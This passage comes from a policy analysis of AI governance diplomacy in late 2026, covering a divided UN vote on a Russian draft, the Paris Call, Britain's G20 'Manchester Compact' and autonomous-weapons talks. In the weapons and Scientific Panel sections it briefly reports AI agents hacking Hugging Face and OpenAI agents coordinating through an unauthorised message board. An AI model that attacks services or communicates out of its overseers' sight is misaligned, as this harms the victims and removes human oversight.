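Ten weeks is too short a time in diplomacy to call the demand a failure. But the Assembly's main drafting season was nearly over, and the next regular chance to pass a resolution would come a year later.

### The Assembly splits over a Russian draft

The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance in late November. The full Assembly was due to vote on it in December, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. The same states vote in both bodies, so the committee's vote is a good guide to the Assembly's.

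The draft affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI and reviews the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. It stresses technology transfer, stronger technological capacity, linguistic diversity, "digital sovereignty" and closing the digital divide. Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh had asked for technology transfer in September, and S. Jaishankar of India could have endorsed the passage on sovereignty. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft has 13 points, requires respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life, and leaves out military uses.

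The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while both Russian reports give 42. Only about two-fifths of the UN's members voted in favour.

The AI draft's 79 votes were a weak result for a text about helping developing countries. At most 76 of the Group of 77's 134 members could have voted for it, because three of the votes came from Russia, Belarus and Mexico, which are outside the group. The committee also approved a draft on trade and development by 134 votes to 3, so at least 55 states that supported the trade draft did not support the AI draft.

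The sponsors were probably part of the problem. Kommersant names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as Russia's co-sponsors, but not Barbados, Brazil, South Africa or Türkiye, which had all asked for stronger AI rules in September. Many governments are reluctant to give Russia a diplomatic success while it is at war with Ukraine, whatever the text says.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, had a different explanation. He said some states objected to putting developing countries' priorities in the text, along with concern that a few companies and countries control the technology. The objections that EconoTimes reports were mostly about other things:

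- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. This was probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, which is due in the Assembly session that starts in September 2027.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

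Diplomats sometimes cite procedure when they dislike the substance, so Chumakov may be partly right. But RAPSI reports that he also acknowledged complaints, made during the talks, about parallel negotiations, selective quoting of the Global Dialogue's summary and too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most contested passages. If those passages included support for open-source AI, poorer countries lost something useful.

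Developing countries disagreed among themselves about the draft. Cuba said they needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour, but wanted states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Paraguay voted against. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

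Agreement on AI in the Assembly has become much harder to reach. The resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue passed by consensus in August 2025. Two states voted against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, and 57 voted against a committee text on AI in November. Although these were different questions, and a recorded vote was routine that day (the committee held one on 12 of its 13 texts), many more states were now willing to vote against a UN text on AI.

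The Russian draft is the closest the Assembly has come this session to the commitment South Africa's ambassador wanted, but it falls well short. Published accounts describe support for two existing bodies, not a pledge to develop a new framework. South Africa does not appear to have submitted its own text, and there is no public sign of a resolution to open treaty talks on civilian AI.

Different sponsors might do better. A text from, say, Kenya and Norway would be harder for Western governments to dismiss, though its sponsors would probably make it vaguer to limit American objections.

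### Who signed the Paris Call?

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary declaration on frontier AI.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as initial signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. All six countries are high-income, though Bahrain belongs to the Group of 77. By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), bringing the number of governments to nine. Sakana AI, a Japanese firm, was no longer listed, which left nine companies.

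Sierra Leone is the only low- or middle-income country on the longer Paris list. None of the five developing countries that backed the Nordic-led Call for Control at its launch in September is on either list.

Sierra Leone probably had little part in writing the text, since its name appeared only after France and Canada had published it. The wording did change slightly at the last minute. The Canadian version calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. The addition matters because António Guterres had warned in September that unverifiable pauses would not work, but neither version shows who asked for it.

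The promise on testing may be the most useful part for a poor country. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of material that could include testing tools. Before a ministry bought a model, an official in Freetown could then look up how it had performed, without paying for an evaluation. But if the results covered only English and French, the official would learn little about how safely the model answered questions in Krio, the language most Sierra Leoneans share.

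The declaration also recognises that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This begins to answer Khalilur Rahman's question in September about who is accountable when AI does harm, but it does not yet give victims anyone to sue. The declaration contains no promise of money, computing power or training for poorer countries either.

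The declaration's safety commitments are fairly loose. Developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. They also promise to have ways to shut down models under their control. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there are no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

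The Paris Call remains open to new signatories, so more developing countries could join. But they would be signing a text that other governments and ten companies had already settled, much as they did with the Hiroshima AI Process.

### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to agree on principles for AI. On the day of the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain planned to take international AI standards to the group. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

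No country had signed the compact by early December, since there was no agreed text. But the G20 would include more developing countries from the start than the Paris meeting did. Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Türkiye are all members, and the African Union has had a seat since 2023.

That seat could help Africa a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the Union's members agree on what to ask for before the first drafts circulate. Barbados, Bangladesh and Pakistan have no seat and would depend on others to raise their concerns unless Britain invited them as guests.

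The United States decided to leave South Africa out in 2026. Britain can fully include it again in 2027, which would be an easy way to show that the compact is more than a Western project.

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, China and Argentina could each block wording they disliked. This makes a binding agreement very unlikely. A short list of principles looks possible, particularly if it lets each country decide how to apply them. Independent checks would be the hardest of the four subjects to agree on, because they could involve outsiders examining American and Chinese models before release. Access to computing power, which many developing countries care about more, is not among the four subjects, although "beneficial use" is vague enough to include it.

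### Thirteen years to start writing rules on weapons

Governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The agreement followed 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

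Developing countries had pushed for rules on autonomous weapons from early on. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, and most Latin American and Caribbean states jointly supported a binding treaty at a meeting in Costa Rica in 2023. Many other states have since joined them. In the General Assembly, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), more than twice the number that voted for Russia's draft on civilian AI.

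The 163 supporters could not outvote the rest in Geneva, where decisions need consensus. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Repeated votes in the Assembly may have made it more embarrassing to keep blocking any progress there, but this is hard to prove.

Russia's position on weapons also makes its interest in UN leadership on AI look selective. In the Assembly's previous session, Russia, North Korea, the United States, Israel and Burundi voted against a resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, said this one risked leading to a global governance regime for AI. Russia and North Korea later sponsored the November draft on AI governance, which excludes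 military uses.

If talks on civilian AI took as long as the talks on weapons, the countries that met at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 would not agree to start drafting rules until 2039. Civilian talks could go faster, because they would not directly threaten armies' plans and the Assembly can start them by majority vote. They could also go slower, because autonomous weapons are already hard to define and civilian AI is a broader category, ranging from crop advice to the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

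### The Scientific Panel in Barbados

Barbados was due to host the Scientific Panel's second in-person meeting in November, around the time of the safety summit in Bridgetown. Public reports do not make clear whether the Panel met as planned or, if it did, what it decided.

The Panel published its brief on capacity-building the day before the summit. Its members must have written most of it before the meeting in Barbados, so we can infer little from it about that meeting. It does show that the Panel can work faster than its yearly report suggests. The Center on International Cooperation reports that another brief, published just as the Assembly opened in September, covered the July attack on Hugging Face and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

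These briefs may be one of the better things developing countries have gained so far. Malawi's health ministry, for example, could not have investigated the July attack on its own, but it can read an account by experts the Assembly appointed, some of them African. OpenAI does not have to change anything in response to the brief.

Zambia's abstention shows how little money there is even for attending meetings. If a trip to New York costs $5,000, sending two officials from each of about 40 of the world's poorest countries would cost donors $400,000, less than the price of a dozen advanced AI chips. Paying for specialists to prepare for months beforehand would cost much more but probably do more good.

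### What comes next?

Jahangir and Hendrix listed the main dates for 2027 at the end of September. In late November, Zambia was still worried about the cost of the second Global Dialogue, which suggests that the Dialogue is going ahead. Switzerland announced the dates of the Geneva summit, but either event could still be rescheduled.

| Date | Event | What would count as progress for developing countries |
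|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Full Assembly votes on the Russian draft | More of them voting for it than in November |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Travel money, and a summary with named tasks and sums |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | A part in writing the declaration before the summit opens |
| During 2027 | British presidency of the G20 | Support for access to AI in the Manchester Compact |
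| Late 2028 | Deadline for the text on autonomous weapons | A decision to make the rules binding |

Holding the second Dialogue in New York should help small states attend, because nearly all of them keep diplomats there. But those diplomats also cover wars, budgets and climate change, so the person a country sends in May could easily know little about AI evaluation.

The Geneva summit's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", could cover almost any agenda. Japan told the Assembly in September that it also wanted to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity", but it had not yet set a date. Each extra meeting gives developing countries another chance to be heard, but they also have to pay to send a delegation.
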